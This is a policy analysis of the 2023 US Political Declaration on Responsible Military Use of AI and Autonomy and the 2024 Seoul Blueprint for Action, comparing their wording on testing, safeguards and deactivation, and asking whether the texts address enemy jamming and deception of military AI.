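The United States made no such promise about a treaty. A week after the summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument covering autonomous weapons. The US State Department replied that it was not the right time to begin negotiations (*State Department response to Breaking Defense*, 2023). The Duke University commentary urged the United States to keep opposing a treaty banning AI weapons, and not to let its eagerness to lead draw it into significant restrictions that the law did not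 require.

Hoekstra's argument is reasonable about definitions, since the expert group in Geneva had met for years without agreeing even on what "lethal autonomous weapons systems" means. It is a poor explanation, though, for leaving out enemy interference. The ministers may have been new to the subject, but the Pentagon's officials were not, and a non-binding text can mention jamming or deception as easily as a treaty can. The campaigners did not press the point either. They were mostly arguing about whether to allow autonomous weapons at all, and people who want to ban a weapon have little reason to ask that it be made harder to deceive.

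## November 2023: the Declaration that states endorsed

At the end of October 2023, eight months after issuing its guidelines, the State Department had announced no endorsing states. By 13 November it had announced 45. They endorsed a rewritten text that American officials had worked out with allies and partners. The new text replaced the twelve guidelines with ten measures, lettered A to J, and the clause on detecting failures and switching systems off was among those that changed most.

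### The endorsing states

Published counts of endorsing states differ slightly, mostly because some include the United States and others don't. Harris first spoke of 31 nations, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*, while Steene and Jenks give 32 for 1 November. On 13 November the US State Department named 45 states that had joined the United States, for a total of 46. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news story of 22 November, put the number at 47. The total had reached 54 when the endorsing states first met in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a study from the Stockholm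 peace research institute SIPRI, gives 58 for November 2024.

About three-quarters of the 45 endorsing states were European. Four were African (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco) and none was Latin American. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a senior arms control official said that the endorsing states, by then 54, came from every UN regional group. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) noted that two U.S. partners, Norway and the Philippines, had not endorsed the text, and that the United States might want to base autonomous systems in the Philippines. India, Pakistan and Israel had not endorsed it either.

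Austria endorsed the Declaration at launch, although it had stayed out of the Call to Action and wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Endorsing may have been easier because, in the November text, states promise engagement "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", so a government can endorse the Declaration and keep campaigning for a treaty.

China did not endorse the Declaration, though it is often mistakenly listed among the states that did. It is not on the State Department's list, and Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post called it "notably absent" at the time. Analysts in her report thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. Dean confirmed the following spring that China had not joined.

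The mistake probably arose because China joined the Call to Action at the February 2023 summit, where the United States issued its own text on the same day. A separate statement between the two governments in November 2024 may have added to the confusion. In it, Su and colleagues report, presidents Biden and Xi both stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The two versions compared

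The table sets the February clauses, as Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced them, beside the November text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | February text | November text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI | A: armed forces "adopt and implement these principles" | Mixed: one shared list, but no duty to publish |
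| Law | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI "only" lawfully | B: "appropriate steps"; states also consider using AI to protect civilians | Slightly weaker, with one addition |
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to decisions on use | No equivalent | Weaker |
| Senior officials | They oversee "all" AI with high-consequence applications | C: they oversee it "effectively and appropriately" | Little change |
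| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | D: "proactive steps" | Little change |
| Care | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | E: "appropriate care" | Weaker |
| Development records | "Auditable" | F: "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Stronger inside the ministry, closed to outsiders |
| Training | Users understand a system's limits and can judge when to use it | G: the same, plus reducing automation bias | Stronger |
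| Uses | "Explicit, well-defined uses" | H: identical | None |
| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous"; a monitoring process for systems that keep learning | I: the same testing; states ensure that learning has not degraded safety features | Slightly stronger |
| Detection and deactivation | Engineers design both abilities into military AI | J: both are examples of "appropriate safeguards" | Weaker |
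| Other safeguards | Against "serious failures" | J: against "failures" | Wider |
| Further discussion | States "should" pursue it | Endorsing states "will" pursue it | Stronger |
| Exports | Discussion includes how to apply the practices to exports | No equivalent | Weaker |
| Information | Endorsing states commit publicly to the practices | They also "release appropriate information" on implementation | Stronger |

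Some changes to the introductory paragraph weakened the commitments, and others broadened them. The February version, in beSpacific's copy, applied the measures "across the life cycle" of a system, while the November version applies them "at relevant stages", which leaves each state to decide which stages are relevant. The February version required AI used in armed conflict to comply with international humanitarian law. The November version requires all military use of AI to comply with all applicable international law, though this adds little in practice because the law applied anyway.

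### Reasons for the changes

The best-documented change is the removal of the nuclear clause. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used the same language about themselves in a 2022 working paper. Su and colleagues report that when American officials consulted allies about including it in the Declaration, they concluded that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp gives a more specific reason, which is that many signatories thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. The two accounts are compatible. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which all endorsed the Declaration at launch, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

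Depp adds that the omission hardly affects American policy, because the United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear review. But it does affect the Declaration, because an opponent feeding false data to an early-warning system is about the worst adversarial failure imaginable, and the November text covers it only through general measures, such as senior oversight of AI with high-consequence applications.

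According to Depp, most of the other changes came from negotiations over individual words. The bias clause is an example. Steene and Jenks trace it to a Pentagon principle that uses the phrase "deliberate steps", and compare it with a NATO principle that uses "proactive steps". The Declaration's wording changed from "deliberate" in February to "proactive" in November. Depp takes the new word as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. It seems more likely that the word changed because more than half of the 45 states belonged to NATO and had already agreed to its wording.

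Steene and Jenks comment only on the final text and do not explain why the drafters dropped the duty to publish principles, the sentence on exports or the reference to levels of human judgement. Human Rights Watch had challenged Washington to define "appropriate" as applied to human judgement, but the drafters removed the reference without defining the term.

The November text and its commentary are much clearer about auditing. The February version used the word "auditable" without naming an auditor, so a campaigner could argue that it meant an independent one. Paragraph F rules out that reading, and the commentary adds that it is "not intended to suggest or require" access for anyone outside a state's defence establishment. Depp counts the clause as a gain because records now have to be transparent as well as auditable. That is right for the ministry's own staff, who should see more, but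 the clause does not require that anyone else see anything.

Paragraph F may also partly replace the dropped export sentence. Read literally, it means that every endorsing state should ensure its defence personnel can audit how its AI was developed, and many of these states buy their systems abroad. A small country that took this seriously would have to ask the manufacturer for its data sources and design procedures before signing a contract. If it got them, it could find out which deceptions the manufacturer had tested against. However, a large manufacturer might refuse, and the Declaration has no provision for the exporting country's government to help.

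Replacing "publish" had a benefit as well as a drawback. Under the February text, a state could satisfy the clause by writing its own principles, however weak, and putting them online. Under paragraph A, all endorsing states take on the same list of measures. The public could also learn more from the promised information on implementation than from a set of principles, because it concerns what a ministry has done rather than what it hopes to do. But the ministry decides what information is "appropriate", and a short press release might satisfy the promise.

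That promise is in the list at the end of the text, which sets out what endorsing states "will" do. The February text had a shorter list, in which they would commit to the practices publicly, use them and promote them. The negotiators moved the commitment to keep discussing implementation into the November list, changing "should" to "will" and dropping the reference to exports, though Depp writes that they abandoned the commitment.

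The ten measures still use "should", though summaries often make them sound firmer. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, describes the Declaration as mandating oversight, transparency and rigorous testing. The closest it comes to a mandate is the first item on the closing list, in which endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures. Because the measures are loosely worded, this is still a loose commitment, and most of what states are asked to do depends on the wording of the individual paragraphs.

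The addition in paragraph G, on automation bias, would probably help more against deception than any other. Steene and Jenks describe automation bias as the tendency to over-trust a machine and follow its recommendations without thinking. An operator who has learnt to doubt the software when it detects nothing has some chance of spotting a hidden tank that it missed. The commentary presents this as a matter of general good judgement and does not mention deception.

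### Paragraphs H and I: defined uses and testing

Answering a question about tracking ships, Dean said paragraph H addressed a US concern that countries would buy AI applications and then use them for something their makers had not designed them to do. The paragraph calls for systems to have defined uses and for engineers to design them accordingly, but it does not rule out other uses by armed forces.

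Paragraph I calls for testing "within their well-defined uses", and each state writes the definitions. Suppose the army with the tank-finding program defines its use as "finding armoured vehicles in drone footage". Trials with undisguised tanks in all kinds of weather would appear to satisfy the paragraph. If the definition is "finding armoured vehicles whose crews are trying to hide them", the testers have to include camouflaged tanks. Steene and Jenks point out that a well-defined use makes a system easier to test. A definition that leaves out what the enemy might do can also make the tests easier to pass.

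The testing should be "appropriate and rigorous". The commentary treats the two words together, as a way to account for different degrees of risk, so the more consequential a failure could be, the more rigorous the testing should be. On this reading, fairly light tests can reasonably suffice for a payroll program, but "rigorous" sets no minimum below which testing of a weapon clearly falls short.

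The phrase "across their entire life-cycles" is more demanding. A ministry that tested its program only once, before delivery, would not be following paragraph I, however good the tests were. Repeated testing helps against an opponent who invents a new pattern three years later. But the paragraph does not say what should prompt a new test, whereas the Pentagon's weapons directive treats a substantial change in expected enemy countermeasures as a possible reason for a new review.

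The second sentence of paragraph I covers systems that keep learning or updating after deployment. The February version called for "a monitoring process" to ensure that critical safety features had not degraded. The November version calls on states to ensure this "through processes such as monitoring". This makes states responsible for the result and lets them choose the method, so a ministry that monitored a system but missed the degradation would have a weaker excuse.

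But its protection against data poisoning is narrow. If an opponent gradually teaches such a system that tanks under camouflage nets are lorries, its shutdown function may still work. Whether the ministry has neglected a "critical safety feature" then depends on whether it counts tank recognition as one. Steene and Jenks say that extra safeguards for learning systems should be proportional to the possible consequences, but they do not say which features are critical.

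The sentence does not cover a program that never learns, although its surroundings can change just as much. The Department of Defense directive is better on this point. Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This requirement would apply to a fixed program facing new netting.

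### Paragraph J: safeguards and switching off

Paragraph J calls on states to "implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures in military AI capabilities". A safeguard can be a standing order or a piece of engineering, whereas the February clause called for features of the machine. Steene and Jenks note that safeguards may operate at any stage of a system's life, including design and development.

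Paragraph J introduces detection with "such as", as one example of a safeguard, so a state could leave it out of a particular system if it considered other safeguards appropriate. The second example is "the ability to respond", and disengaging or deactivating a system follows "for example" as one way of responding. A state that fielded a weapon with no means of switching it off would have gone against a plain reading of the February clause, but under paragraph J it could answer that it had provided another safeguard.

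The change has a decent engineering rationale, because deactivation does not suit every system and jamming can block the command. An interceptor battery that detects signs of deception during an air raid might do better to hand control to its crew, or to fire only at targets that a second radar confirms, instead of shutting down. A switch that nobody could safely use would have satisfied the February clause. Paragraph J allows better solutions, but a ministry can also satisfy it without having looked for any.

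According to the commentary, whether a safeguard is "appropriate" depends on how serious the failure would be. The same netting fools every drone that runs the same software, so a ministry applying the test honestly would have to consider the failure of the whole fleet rather than the seemingly modest consequences of one drone missing one tank.

Steene and Jenks's example of such a safeguard, the self-destruct system on a space rocket, is about the easiest case. Destroying a rocket that veers off course is nearly always safer than letting it fly on, and nobody in the example wants to set off the charge or prevent it from firing. Armed forces often lack a response that is so reliably safe, and face an enemy who wants to trigger or block the safeguard.

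The paragraph also doesn't specify how quickly a response must come. The Pentagon's directive does so for one class of weapon, "operator-supervised" systems, which it defines as those whose operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who sends the stop command after the drone has hit the bus can respond, in a sense, but would not meet that standard.

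### Whether "failures" include those an enemy causes

The first argument for including them is that paragraph J does not limit failures by cause, and the drafters removed the word "serious", which had limited them by severity. The commentary's test is also based only on consequences. A tank that the program misses is just as dangerous whether camouflage netting or snow hid it, so an army that guarded only against snow would have trouble calling its safeguards appropriate. Paragraph I also keeps the February text's reference to "security", which implies protection against people who intend harm.

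The strongest support for this reading is a Pentagon definition. The Department of Defense directive of January 2023 defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, and its list of causes includes cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, "jamming, spoofing, decoys" and other enemy countermeasures. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the list repeats one in the 2012 version, so the American military had used "failure" in this sense for a decade before paragraph J was drafted. The wording may change. The January 2023 version was still the most recent in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and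 the deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new version.

The directive adopts the definition only for its own purposes, and it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, while the Declaration covers all of these. Steene works on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon and knows the directive well. The commentary cites the directive to illustrate senior oversight under paragraph C, but it does not cite the definition of failure under paragraph J, where doing so would have settled the American meaning in a sentence.

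The Declaration never mentions an opponent. Its introduction still refers to minimising "unintended bias and accidents", and the phrase "unintended behavior" is a poor description of some failures caused by an enemy. If an opponent tricks an interceptor battery's monitor into raising a false alarm and the battery shuts down, the battery has behaved exactly as its designers intended. So has a drone that flies on after jamming has cut its link, if its designers chose that response. Paragraph J also mentions "unintended consequences", a broader term that would cover a city left undefended by the battery's shutdown. But the paragraph calls for the ability to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, and in these cases the behaviour may look normal until it is too late.

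There is also little sign that other endorsing states share the American meaning. *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (Australian Government, 2023) summarised the Declaration as calling for legal compliance, adequate training and "appropriate safeguards", without specifying what the safeguards were against. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro* (Ishikane, 2023), delivered at the launch event, described Japan's aim as reducing the risks and uncertainties "posed by military AI", which suggests dangers from the technology itself rather than from an enemy's attack on it. Ceremonial statements are weak evidence of how a defence ministry reads a text, and both governments may well test their systems against deception, since endorsing the Declaration did not require them to say so.

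The broader reading is clearly better for paragraph I, which uses the word "security", and reasonable for paragraph J. A government could still defend the narrow reading, and no court or committee has the authority to overrule it. The endorsing states could settle the question without negotiating a new declaration, because the closing list already commits them to "refine these measures or establish additional measures". A sentence adopting the Pentagon's list of causes would be enough.

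## September 2024: the Seoul Blueprint for Action

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, ten months after the Declaration's launch in November 2023. Preparations included workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and an online event for Europe and North America, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the Declaration, Joyce Lee reported for Reuters in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The safeguards in the two documents overlap only partly. The Blueprint lists more kinds of testing and monitoring than the Declaration, but it omits deactivation, and its endorsers commit only to discussing the testing.

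### Malfunctions and malicious use

Only paragraph 9 of the Blueprint's 20 numbered paragraphs mentions safeguards. Its item (d) calls for "appropriate safeguards" against "malfunctions or unintended consequences", such as those caused by biased data or algorithms.

"Malfunction" is narrower than "failures", the word used in paragraph J. In ordinary English, a machine malfunctions when something inside it goes wrong. A program that mistakes a tank under patterned netting for a lorry is applying what it learnt in training, and a drone whose link is jammed may have a working radio. "Unintended consequences" covers both cases, but the only causes 9(d) names are biases, which a program can have without enemy interference. An army that had tested its program in snow and rain and on unfamiliar models of tank could reasonably say that it had followed 9(d), even if it had not tested the program against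 deception or jamming.

Paragraph 3, on the sources of risk, comes closer to mentioning an opponent. It lists design flaws, unintended consequences, "potential misuse or malicious use of the technology", and the way AI interacts with conflicts, which could lead to miscalculation or escalation. Malicious use means using AI to do harm, as a terrorist group might with a stolen target-recognition program. It does not cover interfering with somebody else's AI, as soldiers do when they hang netting over their tanks. Paragraph 6 is also about misuse, since it asks for security measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing military AI. Those measures would also keep out some saboteurs, but the paragraph does not mention sabotage.

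Paragraph 4 lists electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam or deceive, among the military uses of AI that deserve particular attention from policymakers. Su and colleagues count this as an explicit mention of adversarial attack. They compared five texts, from a 2021 Chinese position paper to a 2024 UN resolution, and found such a mention only in the Blueprint.

The paragraph lists both electronic warfare and AI-enabled weapons, so it could cover a jammer that uses AI and the drone it jams, but only as separate subjects. It doesn't suggest that an army might use one to defeat the other. The paragraph is useful to the extent that a government seriously studying AI in electronic warfare would soon have to ask how its own drones would cope.

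The gap is surprising because Ukraine, which missed the Hague summit, endorsed the Blueprint. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that government representatives in Seoul cited Ukraine's AI-enabled drones as one of the developments that called for a more practical text. Ukraine wants those drones in large part because of jamming.

No paragraph mentions disengaging a system or switching it off. The closest wording is in paragraph 9(e), which calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force. Control arguably includes being able to stop an attack. But a ministry could argue that an operator who confirms a target has exercised control, even if jamming then prevents the operator from recalling the drone.

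The Blueprint contains nearly as little on detecting failures. Paragraph 10 refers to "continuous monitoring processes" without specifying what they should monitor. Under paragraph 9(f), personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. An operator who understands the output and can trace its source has a better chance of noticing a deception. Trust helps only when the output is reliable, which is presumably what 9(f) means. The Declaration handles trust better, because its paragraph on training warns against trusting machines too much.

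### What "commit" applies to

Most of the Blueprint's practical measures are in paragraph 10. It lists "rigorous" testing and evaluation, "comprehensive" verification, validation and accreditation, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training, exercises and "enhanced cyber security". Cyber security would protect systems against intrusion, and exercises would allow someone to act as the adversary. If states had promised to do all this, the Blueprint would be stronger than the Declaration in several respects.

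The endorsing states commit to "engaging in further discussions" and "promoting dialogue on developing measures". These measures might include testing and cyber security. A defence ministry could keep this commitment in full by sending an official to a workshop on testing every year, without ever testing anything.

The verb "commit" appears in two other places. Paragraph 16 commits endorsers to strengthening international cooperation on capacity-building, which mostly means helping countries that know less about military AI. Paragraph 20 commits them to continuing the dialogue, as the Call to Action had done 19 months earlier, so of these two commitments only the one on capacity-building was new.

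Elsewhere, endorsing states affirm, recognise, stress, underscore, acknowledge and encourage. Item 9(d) belongs to a list that begins with "Acknowledge", so states accept that somebody needs to establish safeguards without undertaking to do it themselves. Paragraph 17 covers how armed forces collect, store and process data, which would make it the natural place to address data poisoning, but in it states acknowledge only a need for "further discussions". The word "must" appears twice, both times about complying with the law, which states already have to do. Even "commit" is slightly weaker than it looks, because the sentence introducing all 20 paragraphs only invites states and others to do what follows.

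Paragraph 12 stresses that work on responsible AI can go on in parallel with research and development and does "not hamper" it. Testing a weapon against people who are trying to deceive it takes time and sometimes shows that the weapon is not ready. The paragraph does not forbid such a delay, but a ministry that wants to avoid one could also cite it.

Paragraph J is the more specific of the two texts, since it mentions both detection and deactivation, and endorsing states say they "will" implement it. Slightly more states endorsed the Blueprint (61) than had endorsed the Declaration by November 2024 (58). The 61 include Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state that had not endorsed the Declaration.

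### What further discussion could achieve

In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a paper from one of the summit's 47 breakout sessions, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that testers concentrate on the program and neglect the person using it. They write that many systems depend on a human to correct the machine's mistakes, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether the human will do so.

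They compare a program that is 95% reliable with one that is 90% reliable but easier for people to work with. Invented figures show how the second program and its operators can together succeed more often. If operators catch one in ten of the first program's mistakes, the combined success rate is 95.5%. If they catch seven in ten of the second's, it is 97%. These figures leave out cases where the operator overrules a correct answer, which Helmer and colleagues think testers often ignore.

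Measuring such a difference is hard because a program may need an enormous number of trials, while a test with human operators might have a few dozen participants at best. Suppose 30 operators each face one deception and all notice it. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which operators miss such deceptions is still almost 10%. Simulating the operators would help, but Helmer and colleagues say nobody can yet do this in a validated way.

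Michael Boardman, of Britain's defence science laboratory, told the session that testing must be repeated whenever the operating environment changes, and that this might have to be done quickly and in the theatre of war. An army facing a new kind of netting would need such retesting, although the session's published summary does not discuss enemies. Another speaker, Kate Conroy, quoted paragraph 10 and concluded that tests "need to" include human operators for states to use AI in accordance with the Blueprint. That is sensible advice, but the paragraph only puts the idea up for discussion and does not require it.

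### The endorsing states and China's refusal

Two days after the summit, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of endorsers at 61. They included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Sweden, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* adds Germany and reports that the organisers again did not invite Russia. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) noted that India and Israel attended but did not endorse the text. Press reports said about 30 governments attended without endorsing, but the number was 35 if all 61 endorsers were among the 96 countries represented.

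China took part in the ministerial discussion but did not endorse the Blueprint. Reports linked the refusal to paragraph 5, which calls human control "especially crucial" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media (2024), for instance, connected the refusal with an earlier White House account of China's reluctance to make such a commitment.

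The same language had already caused trouble for the Declaration. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes Jenkins as saying that Washington removed it so that it "did not become a stumbling block", and lists China among the states that had balked at it. The Seoul drafters restored it and added the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The phrase seems meant to reassure governments that had feared legitimising nuclear weapons. It would not have addressed China's objection if that was about inspection or secrecy.

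Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said in *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published by APLN, a network that works on nuclear policy in Asia, that China might expect more pressure to be open about its nuclear command systems if it accepted the principle. But Zhao thought it "hard to tell" whether this was the main reason. China might have been protesting against American controls on chip exports, avoiding an event organised by a US ally, or keeping its options open on the Blueprint's many other subjects. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement it did not help to design.

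China itself gave no reason. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said only that the delegation had explained China's principles. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the delegation's leader urged countries to strengthen risk assessment and personnel training. The Blueprint includes similar measures, so China's objection was probably not to its safety provisions.

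The statement by Xi and Biden two months later is compatible with the nuclear explanation, because it concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's wording also covers the actions that inform that decision. A state could keep the final decision in human hands and still let AI interpret the radar data that inform it, so China could have accepted the narrower formula and rejected the wider one. China did not build on the narrower formula, however, and in a 2025 arms control white paper it returned to a general phrase about human control over "relevant weapon systems", according to SIPRI (2026). The nuclear wording was probably one reason for China's refusal, but there is little evidence that it was the decisive one.

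Paragraph 5 commits the states that endorsed it to less than some headlines suggested. GZERO Media called it a pledge, but the words "especially crucial" only express an opinion about importance. Human control also would not solve the problem of false data in an early-warning system, because an officer in full control of the decision can still be deceived.

### Whether it was more practical than the 2023 text

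The hosts presented the Blueprint as a move from principles to practice. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that the first summit had been more about "creating shared understanding" and that "now we are getting more towards action". His examples were what kind of risk assessments states should make, conditions such as human control, and how to take confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce mistrust between states.

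The claim is partly true. Unlike the Call to Action, the Blueprint lists specific kinds of testing, along with monitoring, exercises and cyber security. Paragraph 11 encourages confidence-building measures, but the Blueprint does not explain how to take them. On risk assessment, it offers only a general remark in its introduction that states need to identify, assess and address risks. One provision is weaker than in the Call, where states said they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions. In the Blueprint, they acknowledge that humans remain responsible.

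South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, was more modest than Brekelmans. In *Closing Remarks*, Cho (2024) called the Blueprint a foundation and said that "developing measures for implementation" was still to come. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute defended the slow pace, telling Lee that moving "too fast, too soon" might put many countries off. His point is fair for binding rules or inspections, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out a sentence on jamming or deception, since every army that expects to fight has an interest in systems that still work when an enemy interferes with them.

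Manoj Harjani, the RSIS analyst who wrote the January 2025 commentary and had also spoken at the session on testing, saw the Blueprint as a step forward that would achieve little unless countries had "skin in the game". By this Harjani meant money and staff. The text gave no guidance on implementation and set up no institution to which countries could contribute. RSIS suggested three remedies:

- Each of the five co-hosts could lead a working group on one subject.
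- Endorsing states could pay for the Global Commission, which the Dutch had set up after the first summit, to support those groups.
- The regional workshops could become permanent, with regional funding, since governments may prefer to pay for a body they can influence.

A working group on testing would have been the most useful of these for robustness. It could have written template trials in which one team tries to deceive or jam a system, and a small country without its own laboratory could have asked a manufacturer to run them. Harjani did not propose such a group. He named nuclear control, legal reviews of new weapons and data governance as the three most promising subjects, and warned that states have no incentive to open military data to outside scrutiny. More money would therefore have helped states carry out the Blueprint as written, but someone would still have had to add enemy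 interference to the agenda.

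## What endorsing states did with the Declaration, 2024 to 2026

The Blueprint set up no body to carry out its measures, but the states endorsing the Declaration did form working groups. They met outside Washington in March 2024, six months before the Seoul summit, and set up three groups, including one on testing and safeguards. That group does not appear to have published anything, and there is no public sign that the second meeting, planned for 2025, took place. The process stopped after the US administration changed that year, although the United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn its endorsement.

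### The meeting in Maryland

In January 2024 Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, said the endorsing states might hold a plenary in the first half of that year. The Pentagon and the State Department did not answer questions about what the plenary would involve, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024).

The two departments held the plenary on 19 and 20 March at the University of Maryland, whose Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) co-hosted it. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* counts 161 representatives, some of them online, from 60 countries. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reports that 46 of these countries, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration and 14 attended as observers without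 having endorsed it. Fifty-four states had endorsed the Declaration by then, one of them during the meeting, so eight endorsers did not attend, although online participation was possible.

Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Breaking Defense that the process was valuable because governments could discuss military uses with each other in private. That is a fair argument, since a defence ministry will more readily admit to other ministries than to the press that its drones fail under jamming. But because the discussions were closed, most public information about the meeting comes from its organisers, in interviews with two American officials and a news item by the co-host.

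Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The agenda drew heavily on American practice. Pentagon staff demonstrated the Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance for officials published in November 2023. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said afterwards that the aim was to get from principles to benchmarks, tests and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

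Several other governments, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, described how they were developing policies to implement the measures. Mortelmans singled out Ukraine's experience of using AI and autonomy in a war.

Neither published account mentions jamming, deception or data tampering. The technical problem CISSM describes at greatest length is unintended bias, which could lead a system to mistake civilians for combatants. Ukraine's officials would have known a lot about Russian jamming and may well have discussed it, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

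### The group on testing and safeguards

The participants divided nine of the Declaration's ten measures among three working groups, which were to spend a year on the details:

| Group | Leaders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards (paragraphs H, I and J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care, auditable records, training (E, F and G) |
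| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior officials, bias (B, C and D) |

No one was assigned Paragraph A, which covers adopting the principles. The division also separated testing from record-keeping, although an auditor needs test records to determine whether a safeguard works.

Mortelmans said the United States had chosen the technical subjects because it had "particular comparative advantage" in them. That was true of enemy interference. The Pentagon's directive settles points that the Declaration leaves open, at least for some weapons, including enemy-caused failures, retesting and response times. The assurance group could have circulated the relevant passages and asked its members whether they accepted them for their own systems.

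There is no evidence that it did. Stewart illustrated the need for defined uses with the example of lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs and cited cases that did not exist. The lawyers relied on a program for something it does badly, but nobody was trying to make it fail. Breaking Defense described the group's subjects as including, if need be, "a kill switch", which is firmer than paragraph J, where deactivation is only an example.

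CISSM reports that the groups' leaders presented plans for the coming year and invited all interested endorsing states to take part, but does not describe the plans. The full group was to meet again in 2025, at a place still to be chosen.

At a UN side event after the Maryland meeting, called "Delivering Concrete Solutions", the organisers promised to show how endorsing states were working together through expert exchanges, shared good practice and help for countries with less expertise. The event's description on UN Web TV does not name a test, a document or a state that had changed its procedures.

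The assurance group may have done useful work in private. A template for testing a drone under jamming would help a small army even if it were never published, and might help more if opponents never saw it. But a short public summary, such as a list of the kinds of attack testers should consider, would have revealed very little to opponents and would have shown whether the group thought enemy interference was part of its job.

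### What governments made public

The Declaration commits endorsing states to "release appropriate information" about how they implement it. A state could do this through a national strategy, an answer to a parliamentary question or a speech, and might not mention the Declaration. To establish that a government had released nothing, a researcher would have to search all its defence publications in its own language, and 58 states had endorsed the Declaration by March 2025.

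The United States described its approach at some length in *Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It refers to Pentagon requirements for testing and standards for system safety, and notes that many American policies are public. The submission provides information about the rules, and the toolkit adds information about methods. The submission and the published accounts of the plenary do not report how any system performed, how many systems have a tested shutdown function, or whether a safeguard has ever failed.

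In its submission, the United States mentions deactivation only as a benefit of AI. It argues that AI can enable weapons to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, which could spare civilians. Paragraph J covers the opposite case, in which the AI itself goes wrong and something else has to stop it. The submission does not discuss enemy interference with AI.

It does describe one procedure that could reveal failures. American forces must report and investigate incidents that may have violated the law of war, including incidents involving AI. An investigation might follow if a drone locked on to a bus, but probably not if the same software overlooked a tank under patterned netting, because missing a tank would not violate the law of war. The procedure therefore detects some consequences of deception, but it was not designed to record how often systems are deceived.

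Outsiders also cannot see how often the Pentagon applies its strictest rules. In January 2024 Horowitz said that the approval process for autonomous weapons, which is set out in a public rule and involves several of the department's most senior officials, showed how seriously the department took its responsibility. But DefenseScoop reported that he did not comment, and not for the first time, on whether any specific weapon had been through the process or would go through it.

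There is even less to go on for the three other governments that the co-host names as having briefed the plenary:

- **South Korea** described its policies to the other delegations. The published accounts do not say what it told them about testing or safeguards.
- **Ukraine** did the same. Its experience would be the most useful of all for judging safeguards under jamming, and it has the strongest reasons to keep the details secret.
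- **The Netherlands** also gave a briefing, but neither account describes its content.

These briefings informed other governments but not the public, which may satisfy a generous reading of the promise. Australia and Japan made public statements when they endorsed the text, but these described their aims rather than any later action by their armed forces.

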